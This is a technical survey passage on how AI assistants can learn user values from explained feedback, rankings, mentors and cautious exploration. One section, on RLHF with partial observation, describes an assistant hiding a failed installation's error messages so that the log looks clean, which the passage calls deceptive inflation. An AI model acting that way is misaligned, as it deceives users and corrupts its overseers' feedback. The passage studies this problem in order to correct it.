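In the running example, suppose the assistant has seen one acceptable action and approves every other action until the user objects. It cites the acceptable action with each approval, and when the user objects, they name one condition that the new action violates.

| Wrongly approved action | User's explanation | What the assistant now requires | Rules that still fit |
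|---|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | | Nothing | 1,048,576 |
| Irreversible | "It can't be undone" | Reversible | 524,288 |
| Reversible, but the user has not agreed | "I hadn't agreed to it" | Reversible, agreed | 262,144 |
| Reversible and agreed, but discloses private data | "It gives away private data" | Reversible, agreed, no private data | 131,072 |

Three explained mistakes are enough for the assistant to learn the rule, but it would learn much less from a plain refusal. If the refused action differs from the acceptable one in ten features, the refusal alone eliminates only 1,024 of the million rules, or about 0.1%, whereas the explanation eliminates half of them. The number of mistakes is this low partly because the rule is short. The same method could make twenty mistakes on a rule with twenty conditions. But explanations also help a learner that already knows the rule has exactly three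 conditions. With labels alone, a majority vote over the 9,120 such rules can make up to 13 mistakes.

After the third mistake, the assistant has the right rule but can't tell that it has finished learning. The user has never said that the other seventeen features don't matter, so 131,072 rules still fit. The bound also doesn't show when the mistakes will happen. If only one action in 200 discloses private data, as in the earlier example, it takes 800 actions on average to reach the third mistake. Unless the user reviews actions in advance, that mistake will actually disclose the data.

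All three mistakes here are wrong approvals, while the strike-out learner's 18 are all needless refusals. A more cautious assistant could start from a refused action and refuse everything else. The user would first correct it by saying that a certain action is acceptable because, unlike the refused one, it can be undone. The assistant would then make at most two wrong approvals. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) proves the general result for this starting point. If a rule has R alternatives with at most M conditions each, it can be learned with at most RM mistakes, and no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer when the supply of features is unlimited.

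An assistant that must never approve a wrong action gains little from these explanations. Naming a condition shows that it matters, but only further acceptable actions show the assistant that the remaining seventeen features don't.

### Cases that don't fit

Real cases seldom fall neatly into a few groups. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) allows for exceptions, where the teacher's answer doesn't fit the groups. The case may be unusual, like a platypus among mammals, or the teacher may have made a mistake.

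One could treat every exception as an extra group, but this can multiply the number of groups. Suppose all actions are acceptable except one. Each feature separates the forbidden action only from actions that differ from it in that feature, so with twenty features the acceptable actions must split into twenty groups. With the forbidden action's own group, m rises from 1 to 21. Dasgupta and Sabato also prove that the worst-case number of mistakes must grow in proportion to m², so this approach guarantees no limit on mistakes when the number of features is unlimited.

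Their own algorithm waits until several cases support a feature before adding it to a rule, and deletes rules that grow too long. Sabato (2022) found that a simpler method does better, in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*. It adds each feature at once and deletes any rule that reaches m features, where m is the number of groups. A rule can get that long only if an exception has affected it. With k exceptions, the method makes at most m(m − 1) + mk mistakes. For ten groups and five exceptions, that is 140. The 2020 formula gives 915 if all five exceptions can mislead the learner in the same way.

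The improvement is just as large when cases arrive at random. The 2020 bound on the rate of mistakes approaches about m² times the rate of exceptions. With ten groups and 1% exceptions, that is about 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. Sabato gives an algorithm whose mistake rate falls to the exception rate. In the worst case, though, one exception can still cause m mistakes. Sabato reduces this to six on average when every group has its own label, but judgments of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" usually involve many groups that share two labels.

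### What an explanation can be worth

Bar Oz and colleagues dropped the component model and asked what explanations can achieve in general. They define a teacher as two functions. One labels every case, and the other gives the feature the teacher would name for each pair of a new case and a cited example. The learner starts with a class of possible teachers. Two users with the same values may explain themselves differently, so the learner has to allow for both what a user wants and how that user explains it.

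Bar Oz and colleagues' measure of difficulty can be described using a game between a learner and an opponent. In each round, the opponent presents a case, and the learner predicts a label and cites an earlier example with that label. The opponent then declares the prediction wrong and names a feature. At least one teacher in the class must be one who would have given all of the opponent's answers. The dimension of the class is the number of rounds the opponent can continue, however well the learner plays. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that this equals the smallest number of mistakes that any deterministic learner can guarantee. The best learner calculates how large the dimension would be after the worst possible feedback to each reply, and picks the reply that makes this smallest. Each mistake then lowers the dimension by at least one. The result doesn't account for how long the calculation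 would take.

When the teacher gives only the correct label after each prediction, the corresponding number is the Littlestone dimension, the smallest limit on mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee. For the twenty-feature class it is 20 or 21, because it is never below the VC dimension and the strike-out learner never makes more than 21 mistakes.

The difference between the two numbers can be infinite. Suppose a case has an endless list of yes/no features, and its label is the value of one of them. The learner knows that a case with every feature false is unacceptable and that a case with every feature true is acceptable. If the learner receives only labels, an opponent can always present a case in which infinitely many of the remaining candidate features are true and infinitely many are false. Whatever the learner predicts, the opponent gives the other label, and infinitely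 many candidates remain. The learner can therefore be wrong in every round, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

With explanations, the learner needs only one mistake to learn the rule. It predicts "unacceptable" every time, citing the case with every feature false as its reason. At its first mistake, the teacher names the feature that makes the new case acceptable, and that feature is the whole rule. Having infinitely many features exaggerates the practical difference, since with a million features a learner given only labels would make at most 19 mistakes. The example also works because the teacher can state the whole rule in one word.

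Explanations can also be useless. Bar Oz and colleagues show that if a teacher explains every mistake with a feature that holds only for the case at hand, the dimension is exactly the Littlestone dimension.

### One wrong label, many wasted explanations

If a teacher sometimes errs, even a learner that knew the rule from the start would disagree with some of the feedback. Suppose it would disagree in at most k rounds. With labels alone and a Littlestone dimension of L, the best randomised learner makes k mistakes plus a number on the order of √(kL) + L. Its regret, here the number of mistakes beyond k, approaches zero as a share of all rounds when the number of rounds grows.

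With explanations, a simple way to handle teacher errors is to run the best learner for a perfect teacher and restart it from scratch whenever it makes more than d mistakes, where d is the dimension. With a perfect teacher, it would make at most d mistakes, so each restart means the teacher erred at least once during that run. If the teacher errs at most k times, there are at most k restarts, and so at most (k + 1)d + k mistakes. For the three-condition rule, a single teacher error raises the bound from 3 to 7.

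Bar Oz and colleagues prove that no general method can do much better than this. For every d of at least 2, they construct a class of teachers with dimension at most d for which any learner, even a randomised one, can make (k + 1)d − k − 2 mistakes. When d is 10, a teacher who errs in one round out of 40 can cause mistakes in more than a fifth of all rounds. When d is at least 3, no general method has vanishing regret.

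The construction uses secret sharing, a technique that Adi Shamir published in 1979 for splitting a secret among several people. If recovering the secret takes two shares, the secret can be the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each share can be another point on that line. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but one point reveals nothing because lines through it cross the axis at every height. A scheme that requires ten shares uses a curve that takes ten points to determine, and does the arithmetic with remainders so that nine points leave every secret equally possible.

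In this class of teachers, each example that the learner can cite has its own curve. When the learner cites an example as acceptable and the new case turns out to be unacceptable, the explanation includes one point on that example's curve. If the cited example really is acceptable, its curve encodes the complete rule, which the learner can recover after ten such mistakes. But if the teacher labelled the example "acceptable" by accident, its curve encodes a meaningless number. The learner can't tell which kind of curve it has until it has all ten points, and it can't combine points from different curves, so one wrong label wastes ten explained mistakes.

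A milder version of the problem arises naturally, even though no user explains anything this way. Suppose a user absent-mindedly approves an irreversible action, and the assistant later cites that approval as its reason for approving another irreversible action. The user objects and has to name a difference between the two actions, but it can't be irreversibility, since both are irreversible. The user may say that the new action took place on a weekend, and the assistant will then refuse acceptable actions on weekends without having learned anything about reversibility. The same will happen every time the assistant cites that first approval.

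The assistant can learn the rule from three mistakes only if it treats every explanation as decisive, including any that are wrong. It could wait until the user has named a feature twice before acting on it, but this would double the number of mistakes even if every explanation were correct. How much protection is needed depends on the kind of explanation. In the component model, d grows with m² and Sabato's method makes at most m mistakes per exception, which is closer to the square root of d than to d. Bar Oz and colleagues leave open which properties of a class determine this number. Ordinary explanations each make sense on their own, so the worst case probably doesn't represent them well.

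### Features that only one side has

The learner must be able to tell whether a named feature holds in the next case. Dasgupta and Sabato state this requirement directly: the feature is either part of the description of a case or something the learner can calculate from it. The learner doesn't need a list of features in advance, but "it would embarrass my colleague" helps only an assistant that can recognise embarrassment. If it can't, it has to learn that concept as a separate target, with all the labelled cases this may take. The explanation has still told it what to learn. (Systems that work with free-form language may already recognise many such features.)

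A conference reviewer of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* worried that the method shifts all the work of building the model to the user. This is a fair criticism for the three-condition rule, because the user's three explanations together make up the rule. But the user never has to state the whole rule at once, and seeing a wrong approval can remind them of a condition they would have left out of a list.

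Suppose now that the assistant has no feature for private data. When it wrongly approves a disclosure, the user has to name some other difference, such as the message having an attachment. The assistant then refuses harmless attachments and still discloses private data in other ways. Under the theory, these disclosures would count as exceptions. So even if the mistake rate falls to the exception rate, the remaining mistakes may be the violations that the user cares about most.

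The mismatch can also run the other way, when a learner ignores the concepts a person is using. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can lead to systematic errors when the learner infers a reward function from the person's behaviour. For example, it might conclude that someone who deleted a shared file doesn't care about colleagues, when they didn't realise the file was shared. The paper proposes inferring the person's concepts and values together, and in its experiment people did reason about the concepts behind someone else's actions. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more strongly that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can attempt to align values. That strict order seems doubtful if a learner can infer both at once, but either way the learner can't assume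 that it shares the user's vocabulary.

A user may also sense that an action is wrong without being able to say why. If the assistant has the relevant feature, it can find the condition by asking questions. Suppose an acceptable action and a refused one differ in ten features. The assistant changes five of those features in the acceptable action to match the refused one, asks whether the result is still acceptable, and keeps halving the set of features that could be responsible. Four answers identify one condition, so twelve yes/no answers could replace the three explanations in the table, provided the actions in between make sense. If the assistant lacks the feature, this search can't find it. The best available sign of a missing feature is that the user accepts one action and refuses another that looks identical to the assistant, though this could also happen because the user made a mistake.

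## Human teachers who err or are misread: results from 2017

To tell a missing feature from a user's mistake, an assistant needs a model of how the user's feedback depends on their values. The savings in earlier sections assume that the learner has such a model, and that it accounts for human error, if at all, only through random label errors or a number β for how reliably the person chooses. But many human mistakes are systematic. For example, people repeatedly underestimate how long their work will take, so more feedback does not average the error away.

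### A reward and a way of planning

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a learner could infer a person's values and mistakes together. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. If π is what the person would do in every situation, a pair (p, R) explains it when p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows all of π, so observing the person for longer would not help.

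Every reward function belongs to some pair that explains π, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. For example, suppose a user asks a colleague before deleting the colleague's file. The table gives the value of each course of action under four explanations.

| Explanation | Ask, then delete | Leave the file | Delete without asking | How the user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
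| The user's own | 0.9 | 0 | −1 | Takes the best course |
| Opposite | −0.9 | 0 | 1 | Takes the worst course |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | Does the same thing whatever the values |
| Copied | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | Takes the best course |

The copied reward gives 1 for each step the user takes, so it counts every mistake as something the user wanted. An assistant that accepted the opposite explanation would delete files without asking. New tasks can resolve many of the ambiguities described in the section on reward functions, but they don't help here, because someone who always minimizes the opposite reward behaves like the user in every task.

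### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair, and argue as follows:

1. Applying p to R gives π, so any pair that explains π also yields a program for π. No such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π.
2. A program for π needs only a few extra lines to become the empty pair or the copied pair.
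3. Those two pairs are therefore almost as short as any explanation can be.
4. Two minus signs turn any pair into its opposite, one on the reward and one inside the planner. The two pairs are therefore about equally complex.

These steps hold in any programming language that can express the operations briefly. Small differences in length can still matter, because under the usual simplicity prior a pair that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as likely. But whether such a difference favoured the user's own values or their opposite would depend on accidents of the language, such as whether its word for "maximum" is shorter than its word for "minimum".

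Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair that people would consider reasonable is much longer than the shortest pairs. It has to specify how far each choice departs from what the person wants, and π does not contain that information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to quantify such effects for each person. The conjecture rests on examples and on the failure of past attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality. The problem of opposite pairs remains even if the conjecture is false.

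### What could settle it

The most direct reply is to make an assumption about how rational people are. If people's choices follow the Boltzmann rule, reversing the signs of both β and the reward doesn't change the probability of any choice, so assuming that β is positive rules out the reversed pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone cannot establish them. They point out that people routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so people must share assumptions of this kind. The assumption needed may be as modest as that people choose the better option more often than the worse one in easy cases. This rules out the reversed pair, though it doesn't identify the mistakes people make in hard cases.

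Another reply is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Suppose Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that his cards are better. These opposite motives lead to the same call, but the algorithms differ because one uses her cards and the other uses Bob's behaviour. Someone who could read Alice's algorithm could tell the motives apart if they also knew what its variables meant. For a human brain, that would require knowing which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

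People can also say which of their own choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann object that these judgments depend on details such as the order of the questions. In one study of choices between gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments for the other side. A learner that relies on such judgments still has to decide which ones to use.

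Practice tasks avoid some of this difficulty. In the small study described earlier, the researchers gave participants known reward functions and estimated how reliably they chose. When R is known, the feedback reveals something about p. The method assumes that people pursue the values they are given and make the same kinds of mistakes when they pursue their own.

### Do richer questions escape the problem?

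Strictly speaking, they do not, because answering a question is also behaviour, so π can include the person's reply to every query, comparison and request for an explanation. A user who held the opposite values and always answered against them would give the same replies as a sincere user, and would even name the same features as reasons. Answers containing 31.7 bits therefore identify the three-condition rule only if the learner already knows that the user says "acceptable" about what they find acceptable.

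But richer questions can make the necessary assumption easier to defend. Learning from everything a person does requires a model of how they plan across all of life, while learning from their answers to easy questions requires only the assumption that they understand the questions and answer sincerely. Suppose a user answers emails at nine every evening. They may enjoy the work, or they may want to stop and fail to. If they say they want to stop, a learner built to rely on answers will treat the late emails as mistakes, while one built to rely on behaviour will treat the answer as something people merely say. The designer has to choose which the learner relies on, because further questions can't settle it.

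The decision matters more when the assistant can influence the user. If it shows manipulative advertisements and assumes the user is always rational, it will treat each purchase as evidence that the user wanted the product.

### Mistaking a casual person for a teacher

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied a narrower uncertainty about whether the person is trying to teach. A literal person simply performs the task well, and a literal robot assumes people do this. A pedagogic person chooses demonstrations to inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes people do that.

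Suppose a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person walks on both equally often, whereas a pedagogic person walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts with even odds and sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, concludes that the grass is forbidden with probability 2/3. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, becomes certain that it is forbidden, even though the person may have just been walking somewhere.

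Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking for any task in which the person and robot share a payoff U. With the person listed first,

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic).

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is, by definition, the best partner for a pedagogic person. The second holds because a person who teaches a literal robot does at least as well as one who ignores its need to learn. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person.

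A pedagogic robot with a literal person therefore does no better than a literal robot with a pedagogic person. The literal robot also has the better worst case. But the theorem compares results, not how much each robot loses by making the wrong assumption. If most people do teach, a literal robot could lose more by ignoring the teaching than a pedagogic robot would lose with the few who don't.

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Participants moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, and each of three tile colours either was safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group was also rewarded for the score of a learner who would see their demonstration.

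As predicted, the pedagogic robot guessed the reward function significantly less often with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one when people were teaching, though not significantly. One reason may be that people varied, since the pedagogic model described only 70% of the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% but was still higher than the literal robot's, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

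A model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour predicted the demonstrations much better, but it did not help the robot infer the reward. Milli and Dragan prove that better prediction can even make inference worse. A model can become more accurate by capturing habits that people have regardless of what they want, and still misrepresent the differences in behaviour that reveal what they want. The literal assumption is the safer default until a learner has a reliable model of how its users teach.

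### Judging behaviour that people cannot see

A sincere person who makes no errors of judgment can still mislead a learner if they see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers fit a reward function to people's comparisons and then train an AI to maximise it. In the paper's model, the person forms beliefs about what happened from partial observations and tends to prefer whichever option has the higher expected value under those beliefs. Standard RLHF treats that preference as a judgment of what really happened, so even with unlimited comparisons it rewards behaviour for looking good to the person.

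Suppose an assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. A failed installation with a visible error message is worth −5 to the user, one whose error message the assistant has hidden is worth −6, and no attempt is worth 0. An empty log could mean either a hidden failure or no attempt. If the user thinks a hidden failure is 10% likely, they will value an empty log at −0.6. Training then favours hiding a failure over reporting it, unless the user thinks a hidden failure is more than 5/6 likely.

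Lang and colleagues prove that this is one of two ways to go wrong. Their result holds when what happens fully determines what the person sees, RLHF learns a policy that looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. Compared with the truly best policy, the learned one must then lead the person to overestimate it more (deceptive inflation), give up real value so that the person underestimates it less (overjustification), or both. An assistant overjustifies, for example, when it fills the screen with logs to prove it did the work.

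They also tested a learner that knew exactly what a simulated user would believe after each observation. It found the best behaviour in three of the four cases where standard RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the feedback was ambiguous even to a learner that knew the user's beliefs. A successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant has suppressed error messages, so the user's comparisons reveal only an average value for the two outcomes.

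### Correcting feedback for what the person believed

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when a model of the person's beliefs removes this ambiguity. In their example, evaluators approved a simulated robot hand because it seemed to be grasping a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner with a model of the evaluators' beliefs can infer that they meant to approve grasping.

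In their model, the value of a course of action is w·f, where f lists its features and w the person's weights. The feedback is w·b, where b lists the features that the person believes are present. The learner knows f and b but not w. Suppose every possible f is a weighted sum of the b's for the cases the person has judged:

f = z1b1 + z2b2 + … + znbn.

Multiplying both sides by w shows that the same sum of the person's scores gives the true value of f. The person's beliefs about individual cases can be wrong, as long as those beliefs together cover every combination of features that can occur. This coverage is also necessary if the learner knows nothing about the weights in advance.

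In one of their examples, a person evaluates programs. The table adds scores for a user whose weights are −5 for a security vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity.

| Program | Vulnerability (believed) | Syntax errors (believed) | Simplicity (believed) | Validity (believed) | User's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
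| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Program 5 contains a vulnerability that the user has missed. If the user judges only programs 2 to 5, a learner that takes the scores at face value infers that vulnerabilities do no harm. A learner with the belief model infers that the user noticed no vulnerabilities, so it cannot determine their weight. Once the user also judges program 1, where they do see the vulnerability, this learner can infer that the weight is −5 and lower the value of program 5 from 3 to −2, even if the user never notices the mistake.

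Prior knowledge can reduce the feedback needed. In another of their examples, a learner needs four scored stories to work out how much a child values four features of stories. If the learner already knows that the child's liking for scary stories is exactly the opposite of their liking for moral lessons, three are enough.

The belief model is hard to obtain because it is part of what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner, which feedback alone cannot supply. Lang and colleagues prove that, when no ambiguity remains, small errors in this model lead to only small errors in the learned values. Lang and Forré show that a learner can also use a broader model, provided it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and still leaves no ambiguity.

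They suggest building a model of the evaluator from the internal features of a capable AI model, and perhaps prompting that AI model to think like a typical evaluator. The model of the evaluator would have to overlook what the evaluator overlooks, and they call this part of the proposal speculative. A broad model also requires more feedback. If behaviour can vary independently along 10,000 of its features, a person would have to judge at least 10,000 cases, unless the learner already knew something about the weights.

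### Many people treated as one

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit a single reward function, which treats disagreement between people as noise in one person's answers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility this can lose. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and answers comparisons by the Boltzmann rule, with the same β for everyone. The aim is to maximise average utility. A method's distortion is the highest average utility available divided by the average the method achieves, for the worst possible population and with unlimited comparisons, so a perfect method has a distortion of 1.

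If each user answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. If people prefer the worst possible option to the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34.

To see why, suppose 19% of users get a utility of 1 from option A and nothing from any other option. The remaining 81% get nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. The average utility is 0.19 for A and 0.08 for any other option. When users compare A with another option, the minority almost always picks A, and the majority picks it 39% of the time because it barely cares. Overall, users pick A about half the time. Every other pair is also an even split, so no method can identify A from the answers, because a single choice doesn't show that the minority cares ten times as much.

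A second answer from each user reveals A. If each user compares A with two other options and answers independently, A wins both times for 31% of users, compared with 25% for any other option in the same test. Linking two answers from the same person provides information that single answers from different people can't, however many are collected. Standard methods don't use this information. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same bound still applies to any method, including the two in the table, that rarely chooses an option that would lose a majority vote against every other option.

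| Method | Training may change the model freely | Training must keep the model close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between about β and the order of β² | At least exponential in β |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The figures are for large β. Nash learning looks for a mixture of outputs that no other allowed mixture beats more than half the time, and it achieves the best possible guarantee. RLHF can do much worse when the options people compare differ from those the model can produce. If nearly all comparisons involve an option the original model almost never gives, the fitted reward function may score that option accurately but rank the others in the wrong order.

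Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF performs when the compared options come from the original model. They proved only that RLHF's distortion can reach about β in that case.

Average utility is only one standard. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that RLHF exaggerates majorities, in effect raising each side's share to the 10th or 100th power. With the 10th power, if 60% of people prefer one of two answers that the original model gave equally often, the trained model gives that answer 98% of the time.

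### Labelers who gain by slowing the learner

Some teachers may not want the learner to succeed quickly. *The Human-AI Substitution Game* (2024) considers labelers who are paid per label, perhaps to train the system that will replace them. They can decline to label a case, but they cannot lie. They are paid only if their labels eventually identify the target.

An earlier example had 1,024 rules, each accepting one case that all the others reject, and ten more cases whose labels spelled out the rule's number in binary. A learner normally needs only those ten labels. If the labeler declines to give all ten, the learner has to go through the other cases one at a time, and the labeler may be paid for up to 1,023 labels. The paper proves that, for some classes of rules, refusals can raise the number of labels needed from the order of log n to the order of n, where n is the number of cases.

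A labeler's refusal to answer also gives the learner information. Suppose spending limits come in whole dollars and the labeler declines to say whether 500 dollars is acceptable. Only that case distinguishes a limit of 499 from a limit of 500. If either were the true limit, the labeler could no longer identify it and would lose the payment, so the learner can rule out both. The paper's algorithm makes these deductions, then asks about the case that best splits the remaining hypotheses. The number of labels it pays for is at most about ln|C| times the smallest number any learner could guarantee, where |C| is the number of possible rules. For 1,024 rules, that is about seven times.

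Someone teaching their own assistant usually benefits when it learns quickly, so this conflict mainly concerns paid raters. Paying for accuracy creates a different problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) points out that labelers gain little from extra effort when they work with an AI tool that is usually right. If they just approve its suggestions, the learner receives the tool's judgments instead of theirs.

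## Asking a mentor before acting when mistakes cannot be undone

Most of the guarantees so far limit how often a learner errs, which helps little if one error deletes the only copy of a file or reveals a secret. In the forum post *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, Jessica Taylor asks whether learning theory can provide stronger guarantees for concepts that an AI must apply correctly in situations unlike its training examples.

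Bounds for random labels do not help, because they require later cases to come from the same distribution. Online learning drops that requirement and still limits the number of mistakes for some classes, but Taylor notes that one of those mistakes could occur on a pivotal decision. Active learning might find the right concept before any such decision if its questions split the remaining hypotheses well. Taylor gives an example of a class where they don't, which has the same structure as the earlier example with at most one forbidden action. Taylor suggests that a learner might prefer the simplest hypothesis, but does not know whether that would work. The simplest hypothesis would be wrong for a user who does forbid an action.

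A reply under the post describes a more modest goal. The learner can at least report its uncertainty, as long as the right hypothesis is in the class and the learner never discards it by accident.

### Right, or "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines this goal precisely in a model called KWIK. An opponent chooses the target and every case. For each case, the learner either predicts the answer or says "I don't know" and is then told the answer. A single wrong prediction makes the whole run a failure. The probability of failure must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know" responses must stay below a fixed bound. Because the bound holds for any sequence of cases, it also covers a learner whose own actions determine what it sees next.

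If the class C of hypotheses is finite and the teacher makes no errors, the learner can predict whenever all the remaining hypotheses agree and say "I don't know" otherwise. Each time it says "I don't know", the teacher's answer eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner says it at most |C| − 1 times.

Even for the three-condition rule, an opponent can force the learner to say "don't know" 917,504 times by showing all the unacceptable actions first. Until the learner sees an acceptable action, any new action might be the only acceptable one, because a rule may name all twenty features. If the learner knows that exactly three features matter, the worst case falls to 1,350. The opponent first shows an action that violates all three conditions, then every version that differs from it in one, two or three features, starting with the fewest changes. Only one of these 1,351 actions is acceptable,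 and the opponent shows it last. With actions drawn at random, about eighty are usually enough to settle the rule, so most of the worst-case number comes from guarding against an unhelpful order.

The strike-out learner makes at most 18 mistakes on the same rule because it refuses whenever it is in doubt. KWIK also counts its needless refusals as failures. An assistant doesn't need such a strict standard for this class if refusing is always safe, but one that manages someone's medication can do harm by refusing as well as by acting.

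Some classes are much easier to learn. Suppose the user gives each action an exact score, which is a weighted sum of twenty features. The learner can calculate an action's score if its feature vector is a linear combination of vectors whose scores it has already seen, so it outputs "I don't know" at most twenty times. For noisy scores, Li and colleagues report a bound that grows as d³/ε⁴ for d features and accuracy ε, ignoring logarithmic factors.

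Allowing a few mistakes also helps. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, show that a learner allowed k mistakes needs at most

(k + 1)|C|^(1/(k+1))

If one mistake is allowed, the learner follows the majority of the remaining hypotheses when fewer than √|C| of them disagree with it, where |C| is the initial number of hypotheses, and otherwise says "I don't know". Each "don't know" then eliminates at least √|C| hypotheses, and a mistake leaves fewer than √|C|. For the 9,120 rules with three conditions, the bound is 191 "don't knows" with one mistake allowed and 63 with two. Allowing mistakes to reduce the number of "don't knows" is worthwhile if mistakes are harmful but recoverable, but not if the first one is fatal.

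### Two unlabelled buttons

KWIK assumes that someone supplies the answer whenever the learner doesn't know it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example of what happens without such help. Suppose an assistant must press one of two buttons every day without knowing which is which. One keeps a server running, which is worth 1 to the user each day. The other destroys the server, and nothing the assistant does afterwards is worth anything.

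If the assistant presses the left button first with probability p, it destroys the server with probability p in one possible world and 1 − p in the other. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more, so in that world the expected regret over T days is at least T/2. More computing power would not help, because the assistant learns nothing until it presses a button. A third button that did nothing would not help either, because an assistant that always pressed it would lose the full value of the server.

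Kosoy calls the state after the wrong button a trap. Theorists usually avoid traps by assuming that no mistake is permanent or that the environment restarts at regular intervals. Some compare the learner only with the best it could do from its current state. By that measure, the assistant performs perfectly from the day after it destroys the server, because it can no longer do any better.

One answer from someone who knows the buttons removes the problem, even though it carries only one bit. A patient learner could have learned the spending limit from random labels instead of questions, but no amount of trial and error can replace the answer here. Help makes this task possible, while most of the earlier reductions in feedback only made learning faster.

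### An advisor who avoids traps

A learner that always asked for help would be safe but useless, so the aim is to ask less and less often. In Kosoy's model, the learner can delegate any step to an advisor, who acts on its behalf while it watches. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take a best long-term action with probability above some ε. The advisor can otherwise perform quite poorly, and even one who acts at random can qualify if no action is dangerous.

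The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether any still-plausible hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action. If so, it delegates to the advisor. Otherwise, as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, the advisor does sometimes take the action, so it must be safe. When the learner delegates, the advisor would take the action with probability above ε under the hypothesis the learner is following, but never under another, so watching the advisor soon gives the learner evidence against one of them.

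Let H be the horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter to the learner. Kosoy proves that total regret grows at most like H^(3/4) and the number of delegations at most like H^(1/4). If the horizon is 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret is 1,000 times larger and the bound on delegations is ten times larger. Regret is measured against the best possible behaviour, so the learner can eventually do much better than its advisor.

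The bound also depends heavily on the number of hypotheses, N. Ignoring constant factors, it guarantees nothing until H exceeds N^6, which for 9,120 hypotheses is about 6 × 10^23 steps. Kosoy's learner also knows the reward of every state from the start, so it doesn't have to learn which states a person considers good, only how to reach them safely.

### Assuming the worst

A finite list of hypotheses may not include the dangers that matter. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of world-models, which can include every environment a computer could simulate. The agent ranks these models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

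Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can also let a mentor act for a step. To decide, it draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor acts if the result exceeds the value of the agent's own cautious plan by more than a random margin, or if every plan is worth zero in the worst case.

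Suppose the assistant has never sent customer records outside the company. One of its world-models matches the real world exactly until someone sends them, after which all rewards are zero forever. The assistant's observations so far fit this model as well as they fit the truth, so they cannot rule it out. If β is high enough, the assistant keeps considering this model, and any plan that begins by sending the records has a worst-case value of zero. The assistant must then choose another plan or defer to the mentor.

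Cohen and Hutter prove that this works for any event simple enough for the agent's world-models to detect, even if the designers have never thought of it. The probability that the agent causes such an event for the first time, without the mentor, is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior probability of the model in which the event ends all reward. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. The method also blocks harmless new events until the mentor has tried them, and it doesn't protect against anything the mentor has already done, even by accident.

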